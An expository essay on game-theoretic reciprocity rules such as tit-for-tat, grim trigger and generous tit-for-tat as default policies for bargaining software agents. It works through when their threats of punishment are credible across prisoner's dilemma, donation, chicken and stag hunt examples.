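# Reciprocity as a default policy for AI agents in repeated interactions

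## Repeated games, reciprocal rules and credible punishment

In game theory, reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Its best-known form is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation were experimenting with repeated games of this sort by 1950, and in the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous with two computer tournaments. The rule is also an obvious candidate for the default policy of software agents that bid, trade or share resources on someone's behalf. The designer of such an agent must fix its default before anyone knows who the counterpart will be. A reciprocal default relies on a threat to punish defection, and the threat is credible only if the agent would still have reason to carry it out after the other party defects. No single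 cooperative rule of this simple kind meets that condition in every game. Which rule meets it depends on the payoffs and on how much the players value the future.

### The stage game and four examples

The stage game is the single round that the players repeat. In it, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each receives a payoff of R (the reward) if both cooperate, or P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff).

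The order of the four payoffs determines the type of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets P, which is less than the R they would have got by cooperating. In chicken, T > R > S > P, so mutual defection is the worst outcome for each player. In a stag hunt, R is larger than T, so a player who expects the other to cooperate has no reason to defect. The name comes from two hunters who can bring down a stag together or chase hares alone.

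Four sets of payoffs serve for every worked example.

| Game | T | R | P | S | A dealing between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Two agents bid for rival contractors at every city tender; each can hold its price (C) or undercut (D). |
| Donation game | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Two agents each hold data that the other lacks; sending a file (C) costs the sender 1 and brings the receiver 3. |
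| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Two agents need the same slot on a shared machine; each can give way (C) or insist (D), and if both insist the machine stalls. |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Two agents can report for a joint job that needs both (C) or take a small job from a common pool (D). |

The contractors come from the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, which uses the same payoffs. The donation game, with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, is also a prisoner's dilemma. In all four games 2R is larger than T + S, so the players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

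A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise, each of the two prisoner's dilemmas has only one when played once, mutual defection. The stag hunt has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Agents may not reach the better one, because an agent that thinks its counterpart has a 50% chance of turning up expects 2 from the joint job and 2.5 from the small one. Chicken also has two, each with one agent giving way while the other insists. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in chicken, since either agent could get 4 instead of 3 by insisting.

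### Additive payoffs

Payoffs are additive when a player's payoff is the sum of one part, f, that depends only on its own move and another, g, that depends only on the other player's move. Then R = f(C) + g(C), P = f(D) + g(D), T = f(D) + g(C) and S = f(C) + g(D). It follows that R + P = T + S, and any four payoffs that satisfy this equation can be split in this way. In the donation game, cooperating adds −1 to a player's own payoff and 3 to the other player's, while defecting adds nothing to either.

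| Game | R + P | T + S | Gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R) | Gain from defecting on a defector (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Donation game | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 6 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Only the donation game passes. Its last two columns agree because, with additive payoffs, a player gives up the same amount by cooperating whatever the other player does. This makes the mathematics much easier. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, point out that long-run payoffs then depend only on how often each player chooses each move, not on how often particular pairs of moves coincide. But much of the theory of reciprocity uses the donation game, and a result that relies on those two columns being equal may not hold for the bidding agents, whose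 gain from undercutting halves once the rival undercuts as well. It is even less likely to hold in chicken or the stag hunt, where the gain from defecting changes sign depending on the other player's move.

### Repetition, discounting and the last round

When the players repeat the stage game, each cares about a stream of payoffs. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's, so a stream u₀, u₁, u₂, … is worth u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …. Multiplying this total by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round, so a steady payoff of 3 has the value 3 whatever δ is. One can also read δ as the chance that another round will follow. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), or two rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the choice between the two readings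 makes little mathematical difference.

Some researchers, including Lesigang and colleagues, drop discounting and use the average payoff over infinitely many rounds. This is convenient, but the temptation payoff from a single round doesn't change an infinite average, so a designer can't use these results to find out how large δ must be for cooperation to hold.

A last round that both sides know in advance is a more serious problem. If the bidding agents know that the city will hold exactly twelve tenders, both will undercut at the twelfth, because there is no later tender at which to reward or punish. Both foresee this at the eleventh and can do nothing there to change it, so they undercut at the eleventh too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier tender, back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting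 or with Incomplete Information*, cite the repeated prisoner's dilemma as the classic case, in which defection in every round is the only equilibrium under a fixed finite horizon. If the agents know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, and each knows that the other knows it, the same argument starts from that limit.

People do not usually behave like this. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not defect throughout. John Nash attributed this partly to human players' inability to reason backwards through a hundred moves. Programs may not have that limitation, so his explanation gives less reason to expect cooperation from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits David Kreps and colleagues with another explanation of how cooperation can arise. If a player thinks there is some chance that its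 counterpart is a tit-for-tat player, equilibria exist in which both cooperate until close to the end. Leaving the end date open is a simpler remedy.

The unravelling depends on the stage game having a single equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two agents can report for the joint job in every round, including the last, because neither gains by staying away. In chicken, suppose the two scheduling agents will meet exactly three times and count all rounds equally. They can both give way in round one and then take turns insisting, which brings each of them 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. If one agent insists in round one, it gets 4, but its counterpart then insists in both remaining rounds, for a total of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Play in each of those later rounds is an equilibrium of the stage game, so neither agent gains by deviating.

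### Five rules

All five rules cooperate in the first round. Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat then look only at what the other player did last.

| Other's last move | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Defected | Defect | Cooperate with probability q, otherwise defect |

The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* describes a reactive rule by two numbers: the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), generous tit-for-tat is (1, q) with q between 0 and 1, always cooperating is (1, 1) and always defecting is (0, 0).

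Win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger both depend on the player's own last move as well as the other player's, which makes them memory-one rules. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the other player cooperated and switches otherwise. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever.

| My last move | Other's last move | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
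| Cooperated | Cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperated | Defected | Defect | Defect |
| Defected | Cooperated | Defect | Defect |
| Defected | Defected | Cooperate | Defect |

Grim trigger defects forever after a single defection, yet it needs a memory of only one round. Once it has defected, its own defection is part of the last round, so it defects again. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) treats reactive rules as the special case of memory-one rules in which the player's own last move makes no difference. In the same four rows, tit-for-tat's moves are cooperate, defect, cooperate, defect. It differs from win-stay, lose-shift only after the player's own defection.

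Contrite tit-for-tat also needs a record of who is in the right. In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give each player a good or bad standing. Cooperating always earns good standing. A player in good standing keeps it when defecting against a player in bad standing, but any other defection puts the defector in bad standing.

| My standing | Other's standing | Contrite tit-for-tat |
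|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Cooperate |
| Good | Bad | Defect |
| Bad | Good | Cooperate |
| Bad | Bad | Cooperate |

Suppose two agents play contrite tit-for-tat and one defects by mistake, losing its good standing. In the next round it cooperates while its counterpart defects. That defection is justified, so the counterpart keeps its good standing. Both are now in good standing, and cooperation resumes. Under plain tit-for-tat, the same mistake would lead the two to take turns defecting. Contrite tit-for-tat is not strictly a memory-one rule, because a defection may have been a provocation or a response to one, and the last pair of moves does not show which. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) lists generosity, contrition and win-stay/lose-shift as the three approaches to such mistakes that research had found by then.

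### When a threat is credible

A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. If the threat works, no one has to act on it, and the equilibrium condition applies only to actual play. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

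Two facts make it manageable to check a rule against every history and every possible deviation. First, with discounting, it is enough to check one-shot deviations, in which a player departs from its rule in a single round and then follows it again. If no one-shot deviation raises the player's payoff after any history, longer deviations don't either. Second, a memory-one rule depends only on the last round, so there are only four cases to check, one for each row of the table. For contrite tit-for-tat, the four cases are the combinations of standings. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) uses the one-shot deviation test this way, one state of the last round at a time. Where a rule leaves a move to chance, both moves must do equally well to pass the test, since otherwise the player would drop the worse one.

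Under grim trigger, a bidding agent that follows the rule earns 3 in every round if nobody has undercut so far. If it undercuts once, it earns 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, because both agents then defect forever. Its discounted average is 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ, which is no better than 3 when δ is at least 1/2. If somebody has already undercut, the other three rows all lead to permanent defection. An agent then earns 1 in every round by following the rule, while returning to the high price for one round earns it 0 in that round and changes nothing afterwards. The threat is therefore credible when δ is at least 1/2.

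In chicken, grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium for patient players but not a subgame-perfect one. After a defection, the rule has both agents insist forever, and each gets 0 a round. An agent that gives way once gets 1 in that round and loses nothing later, so it gains by departing from the rule however large δ is. The threat still deters defection. An agent that believes its counterpart will respond to a defection by insisting forever can then do no better than give way for 1 a round, so it prefers to keep cooperating if δ is at least 1/3.

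The folk theorem says which average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game when the players discount the future little enough. Any feasible pair qualifies if it gives each player more than its opponent could hold it down to. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that with two players the same is true of subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mutual cooperation qualifies in all four examples, since it gives each player 3, 2, 3 and 4, while a hostile opponent could hold a player down to 1, 0, 1 and 2. Sufficiently patient agents can therefore support cooperation with credible threats in all four. But many other outcomes also qualify, including some with very little cooperation. The threats are also more complicated than a one-line rule. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, the players answer any deviation by holding each other down for a specified number of rounds, and a player who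 fails to do so faces punishment in turn.

### What to ask of a default

A designer can reasonably make four demands of a default policy. Two agents that both follow it should cooperate with each other. It should deter exploitation, so that no counterpart earns more by exploiting it than by cooperating throughout. It should recover from mistakes, because messages get lost and agents misread bids. And it should remain worth following after any history, a property called subgame perfection. Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear, which covers some of these demands, but he did not list credibility. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* builds a strategy with a three-round memory from partly similar demands: keep up mutual cooperation, accept punishment for one's own mistaken defection, punish the other player's defection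 once, take the chance to recover when either player cooperates after mutual defection, and defect in all other cases.

It is easy to find rules that meet some of the four demands. Always cooperating meets the first and tolerates mistakes, but a bidding agent that held its price whatever its rival did would let the rival collect 5 a round while earning nothing itself. Grim trigger deters defection, and in the prisoner's dilemma its threat is credible if δ is high enough. But Baek and colleagues class it as a "self-defector", because a single mistaken defection between two players who use it ends their cooperation.

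Always defecting passes the one-shot deviation test in every prisoner's dilemma at any δ, because cooperating once against a player who always defects brings S instead of P and changes nothing later. It also passes in the stag hunt, where P is again larger than S, and fails only in chicken. No counterpart can exploit it, and it has no cooperation for a mistake to disrupt. A rule can therefore be credible without ever cooperating, so credibility is worth requiring only in a rule that cooperates with itself. Tit-for-tat does cooperate with itself, and it deters exploitation when players are patient, but it is rarely subgame-perfect.

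## Why tit-for-tat's punishment is rarely credible

Suppose two bidding agents both play tit-for-tat and one undercuts the other. The injured agent undercuts at the next tender, and the two then keep taking turns. The injured agent could prevent this by holding its price at that one tender, because both agents would then hold their prices at every later one.

The offender and the injured agent choose between the same two streams of payoffs. Before undercutting, the offender compares steady cooperation (R, R, R, …) with alternation (T, S, T, S, …). One round later the injured agent has the same choice, because punishing starts the alternation and forgiving restores cooperation. The offender is deterred only if alternation is worth no more than cooperation, but the injured agent is willing to punish only if it is worth no less. Tit-for-tat can meet both conditions only if the two streams have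 exactly the same value.

### The four histories

The one-shot deviation test checks whether tit-for-tat's punishment is credible. For each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, it compares an agent's payoff from following tit-for-tat with its payoff from departing once, assuming both agents follow tit-for-tat from then on.

| My last move | Other's last move | Payoffs if I follow the rule | Payoffs if I depart once | Following is at least as good when |
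|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | R, R, R, R, … | T, S, T, S, … | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) |
| Cooperated | Defected | T, S, T, S, … | R, R, R, R, … | δ ≤ (T − R)/(R − S) |
| Defected | Cooperated | S, T, S, T, … | P, P, P, P, … | δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) |
| Defected | Defected | P, P, P, P, … | S, T, S, T, … | δ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P) |

After mutual cooperation, following tit-for-tat is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting makes the payoffs alternate between T and S, which is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Cooperating is therefore at least as good when R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). After a lone defection by the other player, punishing earns the alternating payoffs and cooperating earns R every round, so tit-for-tat requires the reverse inequality. Both conditions hold only when δ equals (T − R)/(R − S).

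An agent that has just defected on a cooperator must accept its punishment. Under tit-for-tat, it cooperates while the other defects, so its payoffs alternate between S and T, starting with S. If it defects again instead, both agents defect forever. Accepting the punishment is worthwhile when S + δT ≥ P(1 + δ), or δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P). After mutual defection, an agent faces the same two payoff streams, but tit-for-tat now requires permanent defection, which is worthwhile only when δ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P). Both conditions hold only if δ equals (P − S)/(T − P).

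These two values of δ are rarely equal. The numerators, T − R and P − S, are the gains from defecting on a cooperator and on a defector. Each denominator is T − S minus its numerator, because R − S = (T − S) − (T − R) and T − P = (T − S) − (P − S). Both fractions therefore have the form x/(T − S − x), which increases with x, so they can be equal only if T − R = P − S. This is the condition for additive payoffs, R + P = T + S. The donation game meets it, and both fractions reduce to c/b.

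| Game | (T − R)/(R − S) | (P − S)/(T − P) | δ at which tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2/3 | 1/4 | None |
| Donation game | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 only |
| Chicken | 1/2 | −1/4 | None |
| Stag hunt | −1/4 | 2 | None |

Tit-for-tat's punishment would be credible between the bidding agents only if their discount factor δ equaled both 2/3 and 1/4, which is impossible. At 2/3, an agent does better by breaking the rule after both have undercut. Following the rule then brings 1 a round, for a discounted total of 3, whereas holding its price once brings 0, 5, 0, 5, …, for a total of 6. At 1/4, an agent does better by undercutting at the first tender, which is worth about 5.3, than by holding its price throughout, which is worth 4.

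In the file exchange, sending a file lowers an agent's payoff by 1 now and, against a tit-for-tat player, brings a file worth 3 in the next round. It has no other effect, so sending is worth 3δ − 1 regardless of what happened before. The agent therefore does best to send every time if δ is above 1/3, even just after its counterpart has refused, and never to send if δ is below 1/3. It is indifferent, and so willing to follow tit-for-tat, only if δ is exactly 1/3. If δ is the chance of another round, a value of 1/3 means that the interaction lasts one and a half rounds on average.

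With δ at 0.9, an injured agent in the file exchange gets 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 by forgiving and (3 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), about 11.1, by punishing. The loss from punishing is small when δ is close to 1/3 (about 0.02 on a total of 3 at δ = 0.34), but it grows as the agents become more patient, and patient agents have the most to gain from reciprocity. If the counterpart expects the injured agent to forgive, the threat of punishment no longer deters it. It can refuse once and then send as usual, which brings it 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21 instead of 20, and it can do this again.

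In chicken, the punishment isn't credible for a different reason. Once both scheduling agents have insisted, tit-for-tat has them insist forever at 0 a round, while an agent that gives way gets 1 immediately and 4 in the next round. It prefers to give way at any δ, and the same holds in every game of chicken because P is always less than S. In the stag hunt, the punishment fails after one agent alone doesn't show up. Under tit-for-tat, the injured agent takes the small job while its counterpart reports for the joint one, so its payoffs are 3, 0, 3, 0, …, but it would get 4 every round if it reported instead. The agent that failed to show up has no reason to follow tit-for-tat either. Its payoffs would alternate between 0 and 3, starting with 0 for reporting alone, and it would prefer this to 2 in every round only if δ were at least 2.

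Textbook examples can hide how rarely tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect. The lecture handout *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* runs the same four checks with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and finds that tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/2. Those payoffs happen to be additive, because they are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus 1 in every cell. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat would not be subgame-perfect at any δ.

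### Subgame parity

The four inequalities come in reversed pairs because tit-for-tat ignores the player's own moves. *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988) turns this observation into a lemma called subgame parity. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium, if two histories leave player two with the same strategy for the rest of the game, player one must earn the same from that point on after either history. This is because player one's continuation has to be a best response to player two's in both cases, and all best responses to a given strategy earn the same amount.

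Under tit-for-tat, if player one cooperated in the last round, player two will cooperate now and copy player one afterwards, whether player two cooperated or defected in that round. By parity, player one's payoffs after these two histories must be equal, so R/(1 − δ) = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). The two histories in which player one defected give the other equation in the same way.

Kalai and colleagues scale the payoffs so that R is 1 and P is 0. Tit-for-tat is then subgame-perfect exactly when T = 1/(1 − δ) and S = −δ/(1 − δ). These add up to 1, as additive payoffs require. Halving the file-exchange payoffs gives T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, which meet the condition when δ = 1/3. If the players discount at different rates, each player's payoffs have to fit its own δ, so two agents exchanging files on equal terms could not both satisfy the condition if one expected the relationship to last longer. When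 the condition holds, any sequence of moves is a best response to tit-for-tat after any history. Kalai and colleagues call such an equilibrium "accidental" because it depends on a coincidence between payoffs and discount factors.

### Rules that ignore one's own past

A designer who estimates the chance of another round from past traffic will never know δ exactly, and Kalai and colleagues show that no non-random "reactive" rule can reliably support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when the estimate may be slightly wrong. They use "reactive" more broadly than most later writers, for any rule that ignores the player's own past moves, even if it remembers everything the other player has done. Their proposition assumes that one player uses such a rule without randomising, while the other may use any non-random strategy. If the pair remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium as the second player's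 discount factor varies over some range, even a very short one, then both players must defect permanently.

For the proof, suppose player two uses the reactive rule. Compare two histories in which player one made the same moves but player two made different ones. Player two's strategy from then on is the same after both, so by subgame parity player one's total payoff is also the same at every discount factor in the range.

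Each total is a power series in δ whose coefficients are player one's payoffs in successive rounds. Two power series that are equal throughout an interval have the same coefficients. In the file exchange, for example, the difference between alternation and cooperation is 1 − 3δ + δ² − 3δ³ + …. This is zero at δ = 1/3, but it could be zero throughout an interval only if every coefficient were zero. So in each round, player one must earn the same payoff after one history as after the other.

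In a prisoner's dilemma, each of the four outcomes gives player one a different payoff. Equal payoffs in every round therefore mean identical play in every round, so player two's future payoffs are also identical, whatever it does now. Player two has no reason to pass up the immediate gain from defecting, so it defects after every history, and player one does best to defect too.

The credibility problem arises even if only one player uses a reactive rule, so a designer cannot count on a more sophisticated counterpart to prevent it. A longer memory doesn't help either, because a rule that waits for two defections before retaliating, or one that keeps a full record of the other side's conduct, still ignores the agent's own moves. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a version of grim trigger that watches only the other player. Suppose an agent using it defects once by mistake.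 Its counterpart will now defect forever, but the agent has not yet seen a defection, so under its rule it cooperates for one more round. It would do better to defect at once, whatever δ is. The standard version of grim trigger avoids this problem because it responds to a defection by either player.

The proposition does not cover rules that randomise, such as generous tit-for-tat. It applies to a fixed pair of strategies that must survive a change in δ, so it leaves open whether a designer could retune a rule for each value of δ. The power-series step needs discounting, although the parity lemma also has versions for players who care about long-run averages. The analysis also assumes that both players see every move correctly.

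Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to other stage games. To conclude that player two's moves cannot affect its own future, they need the game to have one of two properties. A game has completely dependent payoffs if either player's payoff in a round determines the other's. It has individually responsive payoffs if, against any given move by the other player, each of a player's own moves brings it a different payoff. Chicken and the stag hunt have both properties, but neither game has a move that is best whatever the other player does. For such games, Kalai and colleagues have to assume that both players use reactive rules and that the equilibrium tolerates small changes in both discount factors. Under these assumptions, the players must play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round. In chicken, they therefore cannot both give way. In the stag hunt, the agents can still report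 for the joint job every time, but they need no threat to do so.

### Aumann's result without discounting

An earlier analysis was far more favorable to tit-for-tat. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) describes a 1978 study by Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, of an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player could respond only to the other's previous move. A player then has eight possible rules, one for each combination of a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. The researchers removed every weakly dominated rule, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, and repeated this until no more could be removed. Only tit-for-tat was left. Aumann called this case "memory zero" in a 1981 survey, because the player carries nothing forward from its own earlier state of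 mind, but the 1989 paper calls it "memory one".

Aumann and Sorin describe the result as "purely computational", with no theory behind it. The bidding payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 illustrate how it arises when players care only about their long-run average. The first round of removals eliminates the version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting and the contrarian rule that opens by cooperating. A contrarian rule does the opposite of the other player's last move. Some of the remaining rules differ only in their first move, which doesn't affect the averages here, so four kinds of rule are left. Each row of the table gives a rule's average payoff against the rules in the columns.

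| | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Contrarian | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Contrarian | 5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Always cooperating is eliminated first, because tit-for-tat does as well against two of the four rules and better against the other two. Once always cooperating is also removed as an opponent, the contrarian does worse than tit-for-tat against every remaining rule, so it is eliminated next. That leaves tit-for-tat and permanent defection. Against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns 3 and permanent defection earns 1. Against a permanent defector, both earn 1, so permanent defection is weakly dominated.

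The last step works only without discounting. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat loses the first round by cooperating. That single loss doesn't affect an infinite average, but at δ = 0.9 tit-for-tat's discounted average is 0.9, while permanent defection gets 1. Neither rule then dominates the other, so elimination leaves more than one rule.

Ignoring the discount factor doesn't make the punishment credible either. An injured agent that cares about its long-run average gets 2.5 a round from alternation and 3 from forgiving, so it should still forgive. Aumann and Kurz's procedure compares complete rules from the first round onwards and allows only the eight on the list. It does not test whether an agent would want to carry out its threat after a defection. The two results are therefore compatible, and only the negative one bears on credibility.

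Aumann and Sorin then looked for conditions that make every equilibrium cooperative, and found them in games with common interests, where one outcome is better for both players than any other. In their theorem, each player assigns a small probability to the other being an automaton with bounded memory, and the possible automata must include every rule that repeats one fixed move. If the game is long enough and those probabilities are small enough, equilibria without randomising exist, and all of them come close to the best outcome. Bounded memory matters because a player has to experiment to find out what kind of automaton it faces, and it would not risk this if one wrong move could bring permanent punishment. Of the four example games, only the stag hunt has common interests. In the other three, an agent can do better than mutual cooperation by defecting on a cooperator.

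### Equilibria that hold for every high discount factor

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) asks for the same kind of robustness without restricting the players to reactive rules. A Blackwell equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. When the players see each other's moves, the strategies must be subgame perfect whenever all the players' discount factors are above the threshold, even if those factors differ. The name comes from David Blackwell, who introduced the corresponding idea for single decision-makers in 1962. The requirement suits a designer who expects dealings to go on for a long time but doesn't know how long, and an agent that acts for an organisation whose members are not equally patient.

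Grim trigger passes this test in the bidding game because its threat is credible at every δ from 1/2 upwards. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem for games with observable moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma it allows the same average payoffs as Fudenberg and Maskin's. So requiring robustness to δ does not by itself rule out cooperation. Tit-for-tat and its relatives fail because they must meet that requirement without conditioning on their own past moves.

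The new work also settles a question that the 1988 proposition left open. In a Blackwell equilibrium with observable moves, a player can randomise only between moves that bring it the same payoff in the current round. The proof again uses power series. If two moves are equally good at every δ in an interval, the difference between their values is zero everywhere, including at δ = 0, where only the current round counts. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting always brings more in the current round, so no Blackwell equilibrium involves randomising. A rule that forgives with a fixed probability therefore cannot be a Blackwell equilibrium, whatever its merits when the players know δ exactly.

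Suppose that each bidding agent gets its own imperfect reading of the other's bid, that the two agents' errors are independent, and that any reading can follow any bid. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is then the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome. Existing constructions that sustain cooperation in this setting rely on players being indifferent between moves, which requires precise knowledge of the discount factor δ. Independent errors are, however, a special case.

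Chicken can be an exception, because its stage game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which the payoffs for T, R, P and S are 5, 4, 0 and 1, and each player reads the other's move correctly 90% of the time. Both players give way in odd rounds. In even rounds, each bases its move partly on what it thinks the other did, and insists half the time on average. An agent that insists in an odd round gains 1 immediately, but its expected payoff in the next round falls from 2.5 to about 1.2, so a patient agent prefers to give way. Each player's rule here also depends on its own last move.

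### What tit-for-tat does guarantee

Tit-for-tat is still a Nash equilibrium between patient players, because that weaker property does not require a credible threat. A tit-for-tat player copies the agent's last move, so the agent always faces a counterpart that is about to either cooperate or defect, and it needs to compare only three plans: cooperating throughout, defecting throughout, and alternating between defection and cooperation. Cooperating throughout is at least as good as the other two when δ is no smaller than either (T − R)/(R − S) or (T − R)/(T − P). The minimum δ is therefore 2/3 for the bidding agents, 1/3 for the file exchange and 1/2 for chicken. In the stag hunt, the condition holds at any δ.

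At δ = 0.9, a bidding agent that faces tit-for-tat gets a total of 30 by holding its price throughout, about 26.3 by alternating and 14 by always undercutting. More elaborate plans do no better than the best of these. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* checks plans in which a player defects any number of times and then returns to cooperation, and finds that deterring them requires the same minimum δ as deterring the simpler deviations.

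This means that if a patient tit-for-tat agent really does retaliate, no counterpart can earn more from it than by always cooperating, whatever rule the counterpart follows and however long its memory. Other rules can also deter defection in this way. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that, for any n, every repeated prisoner's dilemma has fully cooperative Nash equilibria among the rules that respond to the other player's last n moves.

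Lesigang and colleagues show that in additive games without discounting, for any reactive rule, some rule that repeats one fixed move is a best response. To test tit-for-tat in the file exchange, a designer therefore only has to compare a counterpart that always sends, which averages 2 a round, with one that never sends, which averages 0. The first move also matters, because two copies of tit-for-tat that both opened with a refusal would go on refusing forever.

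Lesigang and colleagues also prove that an opponent earns the maximum possible against an equilibrium rule if, in the long run, it uses only the moves that the rule uses against itself. In the file exchange, tit-for-tat's only move against itself is sending. A counterpart can therefore earn the maximum with any sequence of moves that ends in steady cooperation, without copying tit-for-tat or even recognising it. It can refuse ten times at the start, because those refusals don't affect an average over infinitely many rounds.

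Tit-for-tat can be a Nash equilibrium between patient agents, but that gives an agent no reason to punish a defection once a lost message has caused one. Software that can commit to tit-for-tat may punish anyway, which preserves the deterrent but prolongs the damage from the mistake.

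## Forgiving with a fixed probability

When a bug makes one of two tit-for-tat bidding agents undercut the other, they take turns undercutting until a second error. If that error makes the agent due to undercut hold its price, cooperation resumes. If it makes the other agent undercut, both undercut at every tender until another error restarts the alternation.

Slips are equally likely in every phase, so in the long run the pair spends a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection. Each agent's average payoff is (T + R + P + S)/4, which is 2.25 for the bidding agents instead of 3. In the file exchange it is 1 instead of 2, in chicken 2 instead of 3, and in the stag hunt 2.25 instead of 4.

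Making errors rarer does not raise this average. *Reactive Strategies* (Baklanov, 2021) gives a formula for how often two reactive players cooperate in the long run. For two copies of one rule, this rate is s = p₂/(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and p₂ the probability after it defected. A tit-for-tat player that slips with probability ε has p₁ = 1 − ε and p₂ = ε, so s is 1/2 however small ε is. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise reports that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels. Rarer errors do delay the damage. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, the first slip comes after about fifty rounds on average, and a pair that meets only ten times has an 82% chance of avoiding one.

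In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that such errors, or noise, also made people cooperate less when their partner played strict tit-for-tat.

### How much forgiveness a rule can afford

Molander's remedy is to sometimes cooperate regardless of what the other player did. The simplest rule that does this is generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection with probability q. When two players both use it, an accidental defection leads to an average of (1 − q)/q retaliations, counting both sides. That average is 2 at q = 1/3 and 0.5 at q = 2/3. With q = 1/3 and a 1% error rate, the bidding agents cooperate 97% of the time and earn about 2.97 a round.

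A higher q ends the retaliation sooner but makes defection cheaper for the other side. Two kinds of exploitation limit it. A counterpart that always defects earns qT + (1 − q)P a round, which is no more than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P). A counterpart that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R, and in the next round it loses R − S with probability 1 − q. This doesn't pay if q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). The usual formula for generous tit-for-tat takes the largest q that satisfies both conditions:

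q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

The formula ignores discounting. Punishment comes a round late, so discounting weakens it and it has to be more likely. The two limits then become 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)) and 1 − (T − R)/(δ(T − P)).

| Game | Limit from defecting once | Limit from always defecting | Largest q without discounting | Largest q at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.26 |
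| Donation game | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.44 |
| Stag hunt | None | None | 1 | 1 |

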